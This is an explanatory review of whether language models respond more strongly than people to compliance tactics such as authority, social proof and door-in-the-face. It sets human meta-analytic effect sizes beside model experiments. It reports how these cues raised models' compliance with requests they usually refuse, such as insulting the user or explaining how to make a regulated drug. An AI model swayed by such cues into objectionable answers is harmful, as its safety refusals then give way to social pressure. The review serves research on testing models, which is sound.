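# Do language models overreact to human compliance tactics compared with people?

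## What compliance tactics are and why they are tried on language models

A compliance tactic is a way of asking that makes a yes more likely without changing the request. Fundraisers and car dealers use such tactics, and social psychologists have run experiments on them since the 1960s. In the last few years, researchers have begun to try the same tactics on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the tactics work on models too, but it is much less clear whether models are easier to sway than people.

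### Tactics, arguments and threats

*Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein's (2004) review of the psychological research, defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit, as when a volunteer at the door asks for money, or implicit, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without mentioning voting. Either way, the target knows that someone wants something from them.

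Compliance concerns what people do, which can differ from what they believe. A smoker may accept everything a doctor says about tobacco and go on smoking. An argument works on belief by offering a reason to think that something is true or worth doing, and a good reason ought to move the listener. A compliance tactic works in another way. The free pen in a charity's envelope leaves people feeling that they owe something, though it is no evidence that the charity spends its money well.

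Compliance tactics differ from coercion, which works by punishing refusal. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* uses this difference to separate compliance from obedience, because a person can turn down a request without being punished. Cialdini and Goldstein make a related distinction between the authority of an expert and the authority of a superior in a hierarchy. Following a doctor's recommendation is compliance, while following an officer's order is obedience. Experimenters who try "authority" on a language model usually mean the authority of an expert.

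Philosophers use the term "manipulation" for many kinds of influence that fall between argument and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives charm, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples, and leaves open whether all such influence counts as manipulation. One of its harder cases is a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die. The facts are the same, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

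The line between compliance tactics and argument is also blurry. An expert's endorsement is often a decent reason to do something, and so is the fact that most people in the same position have done it, so a listener who is swayed by either isn't necessarily making a mistake. The workable standard for whether models "overreact" is therefore how people respond to the same tactic, since nobody has measured how a perfectly rational listener would respond.

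### The tactics themselves

Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, calls some compliance tactics sequential. The requester makes a different request before the main one, and how the target deals with that first request changes how likely they are to agree to the main one.

In the foot-in-the-door tactic, the requester makes a small request that the target grants, then a larger one. For example, a classmate borrows the notes for one missed lecture and a week later asks for the notes to the whole course. In the door-in-the-face tactic, the first request is so large that the target refuses it, and the requester then asks for less. An employee who hopes for a 10% raise asks for 20%, is refused, and then asks for 10%. Door-in-the-face works on people only when the same person makes both requests and the second follows promptly.

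Someone using the low-ball tactic gets agreement to a request and then makes the terms worse. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a car buyer who settles on a price. The salesperson then claims to have discovered that the car costs $500 more. The fair comparison is with a buyer who hears the full price at the start, because both buyers end up facing the same request.

Other tactics fit into a single request. The best-known catalogue comes from Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who spent years training alongside salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters to see what they did. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page on Cialdini's own site, describes his principles of influence as shortcuts that people use when they can't weigh all the available information. London Business School places their force "beyond evidence and economic self-interest". Cialdini's list originally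 had six entries, and unity joined it later:

- Authority: people defer to someone who looks like an expert. A white coat or a job title can be enough.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position try to act in line with it, so someone who has signed a petition finds the campaign's next request harder to turn down.
- Liking: people find it hard to refuse someone they like, which is why a salesperson spends the first minute looking for a shared home town.
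- Reciprocity: a favour creates a pull to return it. Free samples rely on this.
- Scarcity: things seem more valuable when they are running out, as with goods on sale "while stocks last".
- Social proof: people look at what others like them have done, and a petition that displays its thousands of signatures makes use of that.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as a family or a nationality. A politician's "my fellow Americans" is an appeal to unity.

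The lists overlap. Psychologists usually explain foot-in-the-door by commitment, and many explain door-in-the-face by reciprocity, on the view that the target feels bound to give way because the requester has. Dolinski objects that the six-entry version of Cialdini's scheme is a poor fit for tactics that depend on emotion or a moment of thoughtlessness. In one of his experiments with Richard Nawrat, which Cialdini and Goldstein describe, illegally parked drivers in Poland found what looked like a parking ticket under the windscreen wiper. Those who then discovered that it was only an advertisement were more likely to grant a request than drivers who stayed anxious or had never been anxious. This effect is hard to match to any of Cialdini's principles.

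Dolinski also points out that researchers disagree about why particular tactics work, so assigning a tactic to a principle is often open to challenge. For door-in-the-face, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counts four explanations still under consideration after five decades, including guilt and a simple contrast between the two requests. This disagreement is a reason to treat the principles as names for kinds of cue and leave the cause open, especially for language models, which may have no counterpart to guilt.

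### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and after that they reward it for the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. These later stages include safety training, which teaches the model what requests to refuse.

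At each step, a trained language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token; at 1.0, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one conversation and full cooperation in the next, so experimenters run a prompt many times and count the outcomes. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of Cialdini's principles on a model, ran each combination of request, principle and wording 1,000 times at temperature 1.0.

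Repeating a prompt a thousand times measures the rate to within about three percentage points, but only for the exact wording tested, not for a paraphrase. Jordan found that most of the variation in the effect was between questions, so adding questions improved precision, while adding repetitions did little.

Conversation history also works differently in models. Before each reply, a model processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The earlier yes in foot-in-the-door, or the earlier refusal in door-in-the-face, is therefore in the model's input word for word, whereas a person has only a memory of it, which may be weeks old and half forgotten. Opening a new conversation removes this history, so an experimenter can start every trial fresh, which is impossible with human participants.

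Meincke and colleagues, a group at the Wharton School that includes Cialdini, say they don't know why flattery or a famous name would sway a language model, but they offer two guesses. The first is that the effect comes from pretraining. In human writing, people often agree to something shortly after a credential, a compliment or a favour appears, so these cues may make agreeable words more likely to come next. The second is that it comes from human feedback, because raters tend to reward polite and cooperative answers and may unintentionally teach deference to social cues. Both guesses predict that the cues make a model more compliant, but not by how much, which also depends on how strongly safety training counteracts the effect.

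The group calls the result "parahuman," meaning that the model behaves in some respects as if it were human, without implying that it has human experiences.

### Why the experiments need refusals

An experiment on compliance tactics needs a request that its subjects sometimes refuse. Models grant most ordinary requests every time, so a tactic can't increase compliance. A request that a model always refuses is nearly as uninformative, because a tactic might weaken the model's tendency to refuse without ever getting it to comply. Psychologists face the same constraint with people. In Cialdini's original door-in-the-face experiment, only about 17% of students agreed when asked directly to escort young offenders to the zoo, which left room for the tactic to increase compliance.

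Compliance tactics have room to work on models mainly where safety training has taught the models to decline. Meincke and colleagues tested a harmless request of this kind, among other requests, in which the user asks the model to call them a jerk. For each persuasion principle, they wrote two prompts that match in length, tone and context but differ in the cue. In the authority pair, the user says that someone has promised the model will help. That person is a man who knows nothing about AI in the control prompt and a world-famous AI developer in the other. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, insulted the user in 32% of conversations with the control prompt and in 72% with the prompt naming the famous developer.

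A tactic's effect is hard to measure when the model rarely refuses the control request. In the same experiment's social-proof pair, the control wording already got the insult 90% of the time, so the tactic could have added at most ten percentage points. In a pilot with a larger model, GPT-4o, roughly half of the results hit a similar ceiling or a floor.

Later experimenters chose their requests with this in mind. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, first tested candidate requests with no tactic and kept those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. Jordan kept questions that Anthropic's model Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Some questions pass a screen like this only because the model happened to refuse them more often than usual, and it will answer them more often when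 asked again, even without a tactic. If the experimenter reuses the screening results as the baseline, that increase looks like an effect of the tactic. Jordan avoided this by measuring the baseline again during the main experiment.

Relying on refusals makes it harder to compare models with people, because the two refuse for different reasons. A student who won't spend an afternoon at the zoo wants to keep that time free, while a model that won't insult a user is doing what its developers trained it to do. The tactics are therefore working against different kinds of reluctance, which could by itself produce a difference in results.

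### Amplify, mirror or distort

A model's response to a compliance tactic could mirror, amplify or distort the human response. It mirrors people if the tactic moves it in the same direction and to a similar degree. Ideally, whatever weakens the tactic in people also weakens it in the model. The model amplifies the human response if the direction is the same but the effect is clearly larger on a common scale. To establish amplification, the larger effect should persist across different wordings and models. The model distorts the human response if the tactic pushes it in the opposite direction, works under conditions where it fails in people, or fails where it works in people.

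Meincke and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems "demonstrably mirror human responses", and two paragraphs later that their effects were an order of magnitude larger than those typical of social science experiments. If the second statement is right, the model responded in the same direction as people but more strongly, so "mirror" describes only the direction of its responses.

Distortion is also easy to miss when results are averaged. Jordan tried door-in-the-face on nine models from three companies. It made four of Anthropic's models more likely to answer the smaller request, made three other models less likely to, and left two about the same. The nine effects average to a gain of roughly five percentage points. A reader who saw only that average might conclude that models show a modest version of the human effect, but only one of the nine came near it. Models therefore have to be compared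 with people separately for each tactic, and sometimes for each model.

The answer affects what developers should test. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes Lennart Meincke's worry that people "may not need to be computer security experts" to get a model to behave badly. If models mirror people, decades of psychology research already provide a list of tactics to test, with rough estimates of how well each one works. If models amplify human responses, the same tactics apply, but the human figures underestimate their effects. If models distort human responses, the list can mislead, because a tactic that barely works on people might work well on a particular model, and one company's test results may not apply to another's product.

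Social scientists have a different reason to care. Jordan recounts a growing body of work in which they give models the same behavioural experiments as people, to learn whether models can stand in for human respondents or populate simulated societies. Suppose a charity tests two appeal letters on a model before posting either. A model that amplifies human reactions will probably still pick the better letter but exaggerate how much better it is, whereas a model that distorts them may pick the worse one.

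A developer would like a compliance tactic to have almost no effect on a model, except where the identity of the person asking bears on whether an answer is safe. A researcher who simulates human respondents needs the effect to be the same size as it is in people, so a model that safety training had made immune to flattery and famous names would be a worse stand-in for people.

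## How to put human and model results on the same scale

To show that a model amplifies a human response, a researcher needs both effects on one scale. Reviews that combine human compliance experiments mostly report a correlation, while experiments on models report percentages. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. It is harder to ensure that the effects are comparable even after a correct conversion, because people differ from each other in ways that repeated runs of one model do not.

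### Four measures of the same difference

Call the share of yes answers without the tactic p₀ (the baseline compliance) and the share with the tactic p₁. Four measures compare them:

- Lift is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points.
- The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]. The odds of a yes are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. A tactic that does nothing has an odds ratio of 1.
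- The correlation r between use of the tactic and a yes, also known as phi, is (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(m(1 − m))) when half the trials use the tactic. Here m is the average of p₀ and p₁.
- Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual estimate is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio times √3/π, or about 0.55.

In the 2025 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%, averaged over seven principles and two requests. The odds of compliance rose from 0.50 to 2.57, an odds ratio of about 5.2. The average of the two compliance rates is 0.527, so r is 0.387 divided by 0.999, or .39. In their 2026 experiment on three newer models, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9 and an r of .16.

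The table adds one result from people, Cialdini's original door-in-the-face experiment, with the percentages that Jordan quotes.

| Experiment | Baseline | With tactic | Lift | Odds ratio | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 (one model) | 33.3% | 72.0% | 38.7 | 5.2 | .39 | 0.90 |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 (three models) | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 | .16 | 0.36 |
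| Cialdini's zoo request (people) | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3 | 5.0 | .35 | 0.89 |

One famous early experiment on people evidently produced an effect as large as the larger of the two model results, but the fair comparison is with the average of many human experiments.

A second way to calculate r starts from d. For groups of equal size, easystats, a family of packages for the statistics language R, uses the formula r = d / √(d² + 4). This r estimates the correlation between the tactic and an underlying willingness to comply, whereas phi is the correlation between the tactic and the yes-or-no response. The two methods give similar results for the two model experiments (.41 against .39, and .18 against .16), but not when compliance rates are near 0% or 100%.

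### What the baseline does to each measure

A high baseline leaves little room for lift but doesn't limit the odds ratio, so the two measures can rank the same tactics in opposite orders. When Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini how to make a regulated drug, social proof raised compliance from 1.0% to 17.5%, and scarcity raised it from 47.9% to 77.0%. Scarcity has the larger lift (29.1 percentage points against 16.5), but social proof has by far the larger odds ratio (21 against 3.6). Phi is almost equal for the two tactics, at .30 for scarcity and .28 for social proof.

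Developers need lift, because it measures how many extra requests the model grants. The odds ratio is usually better for comparing the strength of tactics across baselines, since the same odds ratio of 1.65 adds twelve points to a baseline of 35% but only three to a baseline of 5%. If a study with a very low baseline reports a correlation without explaining how it was calculated, readers have to find out, because the method can change the value considerably. For the social-proof result, calculating r through d gives .64, while phi is .28.

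Knowing the baseline also makes the conversion to d more accurate. CRAN's *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios* gives an example where the researcher knows only whether each worker's salary is high or low. The standard formula gives a difference of 0.67 standard deviations between senior and other workers, while the version that uses the baseline rate gives the correct 0.73. Publishing both percentages lets readers calculate any of these measures.

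The odds ratio is not a useful measure when compliance reaches 100%. In the 2025 experiment's insult request, the commitment prompt raised compliance from 18.8% to 100%, and the odds ratio is infinite because there were no refusals to divide by. Statisticians often add half a case to each count to get a finite value. With a thousand runs per condition, this gives an odds ratio of about 8,600. With two thousand runs and the same percentages, it would give about 17,000, so the result mostly reflects the number of runs.

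Pooling requests with different baseline compliance rates can shrink the odds ratio. Suppose a model grants one request 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and a tactic multiplies the odds of a yes by five for both. Compliance rises to about 36% on the first request and 98% on the second. The average rises from 50% to 67%, an odds ratio of only about 2, even though the odds ratio for each request is 5.

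The 2025 experiment shows this on real data. It has fourteen combinations of request and principle, with baselines from 0.7% to 99.9%. The two commitment results have infinite odds ratios, so they are left out here. Pooling the percentages for the other twelve gives an odds ratio of 3.5, while the geometric mean of their separate odds ratios is 6.4. One very large result, for authority on the drug request, accounts for some of the gap, but without it the figures are still 2.7 and 4.4.

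Meta-analysts of human studies calculate an effect within each study and then average the effects. The odds ratios of 5.2 and 1.9 come from percentages pooled over different requests and principles, so they are probably lower than a meta-analyst would get from the same conversations. Lift doesn't have this problem because, with equal numbers of runs, averaging the separate lifts gives the same result as calculating lift from the pooled percentages.

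### Why an equal push can look larger in a model

Pooling people with different baseline compliance rates also shrinks the odds ratio. The two requests in the example could instead be two kinds of people, one that nearly always refuses and one that nearly always agrees. If an experimenter asks each person once, only the pooled results are visible, and the odds ratio is near 2 even though the tactic multiplied every person's odds of agreeing by five. With a model, the experimenter can put the same request to the same respondent a thousand times and measure the fivefold increase.

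A threshold model makes this exact. Suppose a respondent says yes whenever their willingness is above zero. Willingness is the sum of an inclination a towards the request, a push b from the tactic, and random noise. If the noise follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution with scale s (a larger s means more spread), the chance of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b)/s)).

In an experiment on people, the noise includes everything that separates one participant from the next, such as how busy or generous they are. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model differ only in the random draw of tokens. Sometimes even that does little. When Jordan repeated each condition ten times on GPT-5.6 sol, an OpenAI model, 23% of the pairs of final replies matched character for character. (For seven of the other eight models the figure was below 1%, though replies with different words can of course reach the same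 verdict.)

Take a baseline of 35% and a push of 0.5:

- With a noise scale of 1, a 35% baseline means an inclination of −0.62. The push raises it to −0.12, and compliance rises to 47%.
- With a noise scale of 0.25, the same baseline means an inclination of only −0.15. The push raises it to 0.35, which is 1.38 once divided by the noise scale, and compliance rises to 80%.

The same push raises compliance by 12 points in one case and 45 in the other. In this model, the logarithm of the odds ratio is the push divided by the noise (b/s), so a quarter of the noise raises the odds ratio to the fourth power. An odds ratio of 1.5 in people would become 5.1 in a language model that was no more sensitive to the tactic than people were, which is about the size of the pooled result from 2025.

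Converting to Cohen's d doesn't remove the problem. The factor π/√3 in the formula is the standard deviation of logistic noise with a scale of 1, so d is the push divided by the noise's standard deviation. All four measures are calculated from two percentages, which aren't enough to distinguish a strong push from weak noise.

When respondents answer on a rating scale, a narrow spread is visible in the data. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had current models play the participants in fifteen published experiments. For one pair of conditions, each of three frontier models produced no variation. Ye and colleagues argue that training models to give preferred answers narrows their responses, and that this is why models exaggerate many kinds of standardized effect. With yes-or-no answers, the variance can't reveal this narrowing because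 it depends only on the percentage who say yes. If 35% say yes, the variance is the same whether the answers come from a thousand different people or a thousand runs of a model.

Some researchers try to restore the missing differences by giving each run a persona. In a pilot by Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, the variance of the models' answers was 2.4 times as large with personas as without, which makes the standard deviation about 1.5 times as large. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, built a separate prompt from each human observation in a survey experiment, but the effect sizes still varied from model to model and didn't consistently match the human ones. Restoring some human variety therefore doesn't guarantee human-sized effects. The noise scale of 0.25 is an illustration, because none of these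 experiments measured refusals and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure for compliance.

An 80% compliance rate is a problem for a model's developer whatever the noise scale, but the scale matters for the claim that the model is more sensitive than people to, say, a famous name. One way to test that claim would be to compare the effect of the name with the effect of another change to the request, such as halving the work involved, in people and in the model separately. Dividing one log odds ratio by the other for each cancels the noise scale, so the two results can be compared.

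### Many runs of one wording

Meincke and colleagues' 2026 experiment comprised 126,000 conversations, with 500 runs for every combination of three models, six requests, seven principles and two versions of the prompt. Each principle had 18,000 conversations, enough to measure its lift to within about one and a half points if every conversation counted as independent. But all 18,000 used the same prompt pair, with only the requested substance changed, so the narrow interval describes the lift from that pair, which is only one example of a principle such as authority.

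Wording can matter a great deal. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested how far an assertively framed prompt moves models towards a particular answer. The effect was 42.5 percentage points with one family of wording, 28.5 with a second and 20.1 with a third. In a separate check on one model, a paraphrase in Twi cut the share of target answers from 70.8% to 4.2%. Meincke and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect when they varied the requests. Adding three more insults and two more drugs reduced the average lift from 38.7 points to 28.4 and changed the ranking of most of the principles.

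Runs of the same prompt resemble each other because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares them to the answers of one participant who reads forty sentences. Treating those answers as if they came from forty people is a mistake known as pseudoreplication.

A standard formula gives the effective number of observations when prompts are run repeatedly. If each prompt has n runs and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, it is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found a ρ of 0.171. The responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were too narrow by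 a factor of about 2.3.

The same formula implies that repeated runs of a single prompt, however many, provide no more information than 1/ρ independent observations. If ρ were 0.171 for compliance tactics as well, a thousand runs of one prompt would provide about as much information as six different prompts run once each. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which counting every generation separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

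The remedy is to treat the request or the wording as the unit of analysis. Jordan did this with 60 questions, subtracting the baseline rate from the rate with the tactic for each question and averaging the 60 differences. To get a confidence interval, Jordan drew 60 questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average, repeating this 10,000 times. On Opus 5, the effect had a standard deviation of 31 points between questions. Increasing the runs per question from one to ten narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 points to 8.6, while increasing the number of questions from ten to sixty, with ten runs each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

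Even this interval applies only to questions like the ones tested. All 60 of Jordan's questions follow one template, which asks for a negative verdict on some class of institution. The results are also hard to generalize to other models, because three is a small sample. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only.

Psychologists have made the same mistake with people when they tested many participants on one script and generalized to all scripts. They call this the fixed-effect fallacy, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to prompts. But a meta-analysis of human experiments draws on work by many teams, each with its own request and script. Comparing its average with the result of one prompt pair means comparing the typical human effect with a single model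 result that might be unusual.

### Borderline requests, AI graders and unpublished studies

Experimenters select requests that models sometimes grant and sometimes refuse, so the lift they measure describes borderline requests. When Jordan retried requests that six models had refused in public test sets, between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, were sometimes answered and sometimes refused. A tactic that raises compliance by twenty percentage points on such requests might add almost nothing across all the requests a model refuses.

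A request that is borderline for one model can also be far from borderline for another. Jordan screened the 60 questions only on Opus 5. With no tactic, Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time and the older Opus 4.8 answered 3.7% of the time. Door-in-the-face raised the rate by 36.5 percentage points on Opus 5 and 13.7 on Opus 4.8, but the odds ratio was slightly larger for Opus 4.8 (5.4, compared with 4.6 for Opus 5).

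In one batch of Jordan's requests that had drawn mixed responses, compliance was 42.3% at screening and 23.1% when the models got the same requests again. Using the screening figure as the baseline would have made a tactic with no effect seem to lower compliance by 19 points.

Experimenters then have to decide what counts as a yes. A student either agrees to go to the zoo or doesn't, but a model may give half an answer surrounded by warnings, and experimenters have another model grade the replies. Meincke and colleagues had theirs grade each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about .73 with those of two human raters. Jordan used two grading models from companies other than the tested model's and counted a reply as a yes only when both graders did. On a deliberately difficult sample, their combined grades matched a human reader's 91% of the time.

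If a grader makes errors at the same rates with and without the tactic, the measured lift will be smaller than the true lift. For example, if a grader recognizes 90% of real yes answers and mistakes 5% of refusals for a yes, a true lift of 16 points is measured as 13.6. The more serious risk is that a tactic alters the style of the replies and so changes how often the grader errs. For five of Jordan's nine models, the two graders disagreed at different rates with and without the tactic. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they disagreed about 20% to 28% of replies, depending on the condition. The tactic's effect on that model could range from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 18, depending on how one settles the disputed replies.

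The main worry about the human results is selective publication. Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, and small experiments reach significance only when the measured effect happens to be large. Suppose a tactic raises compliance from 35% to 45%, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. At that size, a lift must be about 19 points to be significant, so if only significant results are published, every published experiment reports nearly double the true 10-point lift or more. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) notes that replications with new data have repeatedly found weaker effects than the original studies.

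If published human effects are too large, a model that matches them is responding more strongly than people do. This error makes models look less sensitive relative to people, while the noise problem makes them look more sensitive than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. Experiments on models can also have a selection problem, because trying another wording takes little effort. Lin asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a striking prompt pair was the first one the experimenter wrote or the best of fifty.

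## How strongly the tactics work on people

In most meta-analyses of human experiments, sequential requests raise compliance by about 8 to 20 percentage points for a request that a third of people would grant anyway. The experiments that made these tactics famous found much larger effects, so whether a language model looks oversensitive depends heavily on which human figure it is compared with.

### The first experiments

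Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced foot-in-the-door in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let a team of five or six men spend two hours in her home listing the household products she used. When this was the only request, 22.2% agreed. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 52.8% agreed. A third group had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33.3% of them later agreed to the visit. The effect may therefore depend on doing the small favour as well as agreeing to it, though with 36 women in each group, the gap between 33.3% and 52.8% is only seven women.

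Freedman and Fraser's second experiment (1966) asked residents to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Of those asked directly, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76.0% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. The odds ratio is about 16, three times the pooled odds ratio for GPT-4o mini in 2025.

Cialdini's original door-in-the-face experiment was just as small. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that it had 72 students split across three groups. The rise from 16.7% to 50.0% was therefore from four students to twelve, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 8 to 58 percentage points. An experiment of this size can show that a tactic works, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how well it works.

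### What the meta-analyses found

When compliance is neither rare nor nearly universal, the correlation between using a tactic and getting compliance nearly equals the increase in the compliance rate, so an r of .15 means an increase of about 15 percentage points.

*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) found that the tactic had a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies it collected showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In three experiments on recruiting blood donors, for instance, the tactic increased neither promises to give blood nor actual donations.

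Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, estimated the effect of foot-in-the-door at r = .17 and door-in-the-face at r = .15. They describe both effects as small "even under optimal conditions", so these figures are closer to a best case than to an average across all the conditions researchers had tried.

In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) offers an explanation for the tactic's mixed record. He identifies six psychological processes that a small first request can set off, some of which make people less likely to agree to a later one. People who have granted a favour may come to see themselves as helpful or want to be consistent, but they may also feel pressured and push back, a response psychologists call reactance. Burger argues that the balance among these processes determines whether the tactic raises compliance, lowers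 it or has no effect.

The most recent synthesis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), found a somewhat larger effect. It looked only at foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests (requests to help, volunteer or give to charity). The effect was 0.44 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.59. That corresponds to an r of about .21, and the older estimate of r = .17 falls within the interval when converted to the same scale.

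There are more meta-analyses of door-in-the-face, and their estimates are fairly consistent. O'Keefe and Hale (2001) found an odds ratio of 1.46, enough to raise compliance from 35% to 44%. Feeley and colleagues (2012) analysed verbal agreement and actual behaviour separately. They found an effect of r = .126 across 78 comparisons of verbal agreement, and r = .052 across 39 comparisons of behaviour, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The University at Buffalo (2012) said when announcing the result that the tactic may get people to agree to a donation but not to follow through.

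The newest review, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports an effect of .14 on promises, from 89 comparisons, and .08 on behaviour, from 53. Both are now statistically significant. The effect on behaviour has grown over the years, while the effect on promises has stayed flat. If every comparison counted equally and the older ones were unchanged, the fourteen extra behavioural comparisons would have to average about .16 to raise the average effect on behaviour from .052 to .08. The claim that door-in-the-face changes what people do therefore depends heavily on a small number of recent experiments.

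Burger and Caputo list the raw counts from 19 published studies of the low-ball tactic, in which 53.7% of people agreed after a low-ball and 32.6% agreed when they heard the full terms at the start. They report an odds ratio of 2.41. The percentages pool all 1,749 people as if they had been in one experiment. Counting each study as a single observation instead gives an average increase in agreement of 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 32. Individual studies ranged from a 15-point decrease to a 71-point increase.

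*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covers 23 studies and 4,733 people, and reports an average r of .16 and an average odds ratio of 2.47. These don't quite match, because if a third of people agreed without the tactic, an odds ratio of 2.47 would mean an r of about .22. Studies where very few people agreed without it may partly explain this, since their odds ratios can be very large. In one study on Burger and Caputo's list, 75% of people agreed after a low-ball and one person in 24 agreed without it, an odds ratio of 69.

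The pique technique has the largest average effect. It involves asking for an oddly specific amount, such as 37 cents instead of a quarter. The strange request is meant to interrupt the passer-by's habit of refusing and make them think about it. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* (2017) found r = .27 over 17 comparisons. People were also more likely to ask what the money was for. The effect was stronger in France than elsewhere, so it is risky to treat .27 as a general figure for people.

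The table converts each result into the increase in compliance it would imply from a baseline of 35%, which is close to the baseline in both experiments by Meincke and colleagues.

| Tactic | Meta-analysis | Reported effect | Lift from 35%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door, good conditions | Dillard and colleagues | r = .17 | 17 |
| Foot-in-the-door, prosocial requests | Ferguson and colleagues | g = 0.44 | 19 (interval 13 to 26) |
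| Door-in-the-face, good conditions | Dillard and colleagues | r = .15 | 15 |
| Door-in-the-face | O'Keefe and Hale | odds ratio 1.46 | 9 |
| Door-in-the-face, promises | *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* | r = .14 | 14 |
| Door-in-the-face, acts | *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* | r = .08 | 8 |
| Low-ball | Burger and Caputo | r = .21 | 21 |
| Low-ball | *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* | r = .16 | 16 |
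| Pique | *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* | r = .27 | 27 |

The 38.7-point increase in compliance for GPT-4o mini is larger than any effect in the table, while the 16-point increase for three newer models is typical of the effects on people. The comparison is rough because the model experiments used Cialdini's seven principles, and the table mostly covers sequential requests.

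### Direct replications

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. It avoids some of the problems of a meta-analysis because researchers who repeat a famous experiment can usually publish whatever they find.

Foot-in-the-door has replicated poorly. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated Freedman and Fraser's procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell between the two dates, so people may have become warier of requests from strangers. According to the paper, no later study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

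Door-in-the-face has held up better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the zoo request with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. The extreme request was to spend two hours a week for at least two years as a kind of older sibling to a young offender. Of those who refused, 51.3% then agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 37.9% of those asked only about the zoo, according to the results table reproduced in a reader's notes on Hypothes.is (2021). In the original 1975 experiment, the third in Cialdini's paper, the figures were 54.1% and 33.3%.

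The replication succeeded, but the lift shrank from 21 points to 13. That is a correlation of about .13, almost exactly the average for promises. The result was only just significant (p = .034), and the interval around the 13 points runs from about 1 to 26. Genschow and colleagues left out anyone who accepted the extreme request. This probably made the estimate slightly low, because it removed the most willing people from the group that got the tactic.

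A third group in Cologne first heard a request about as small as the zoo trip, and only 29.6% of them agreed to the trip. Hearing two requests is evidently not enough to produce the effect, and Genschow and colleagues take this as support for the view that people repay a concession. An earlier meta-analysis fits that view less well. It found that bigger concessions didn't produce a bigger effect, though they should if people were repaying them.

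FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 1975 paper, which is few for such a well-known finding.

### Conditions that the tactics depend on

A tactic's average effect across many experiments doesn't show the conditions under which it fails. Several of these conditions matter for models, because a chatbot test fixes some of them in ways that experiments on people usually don't.

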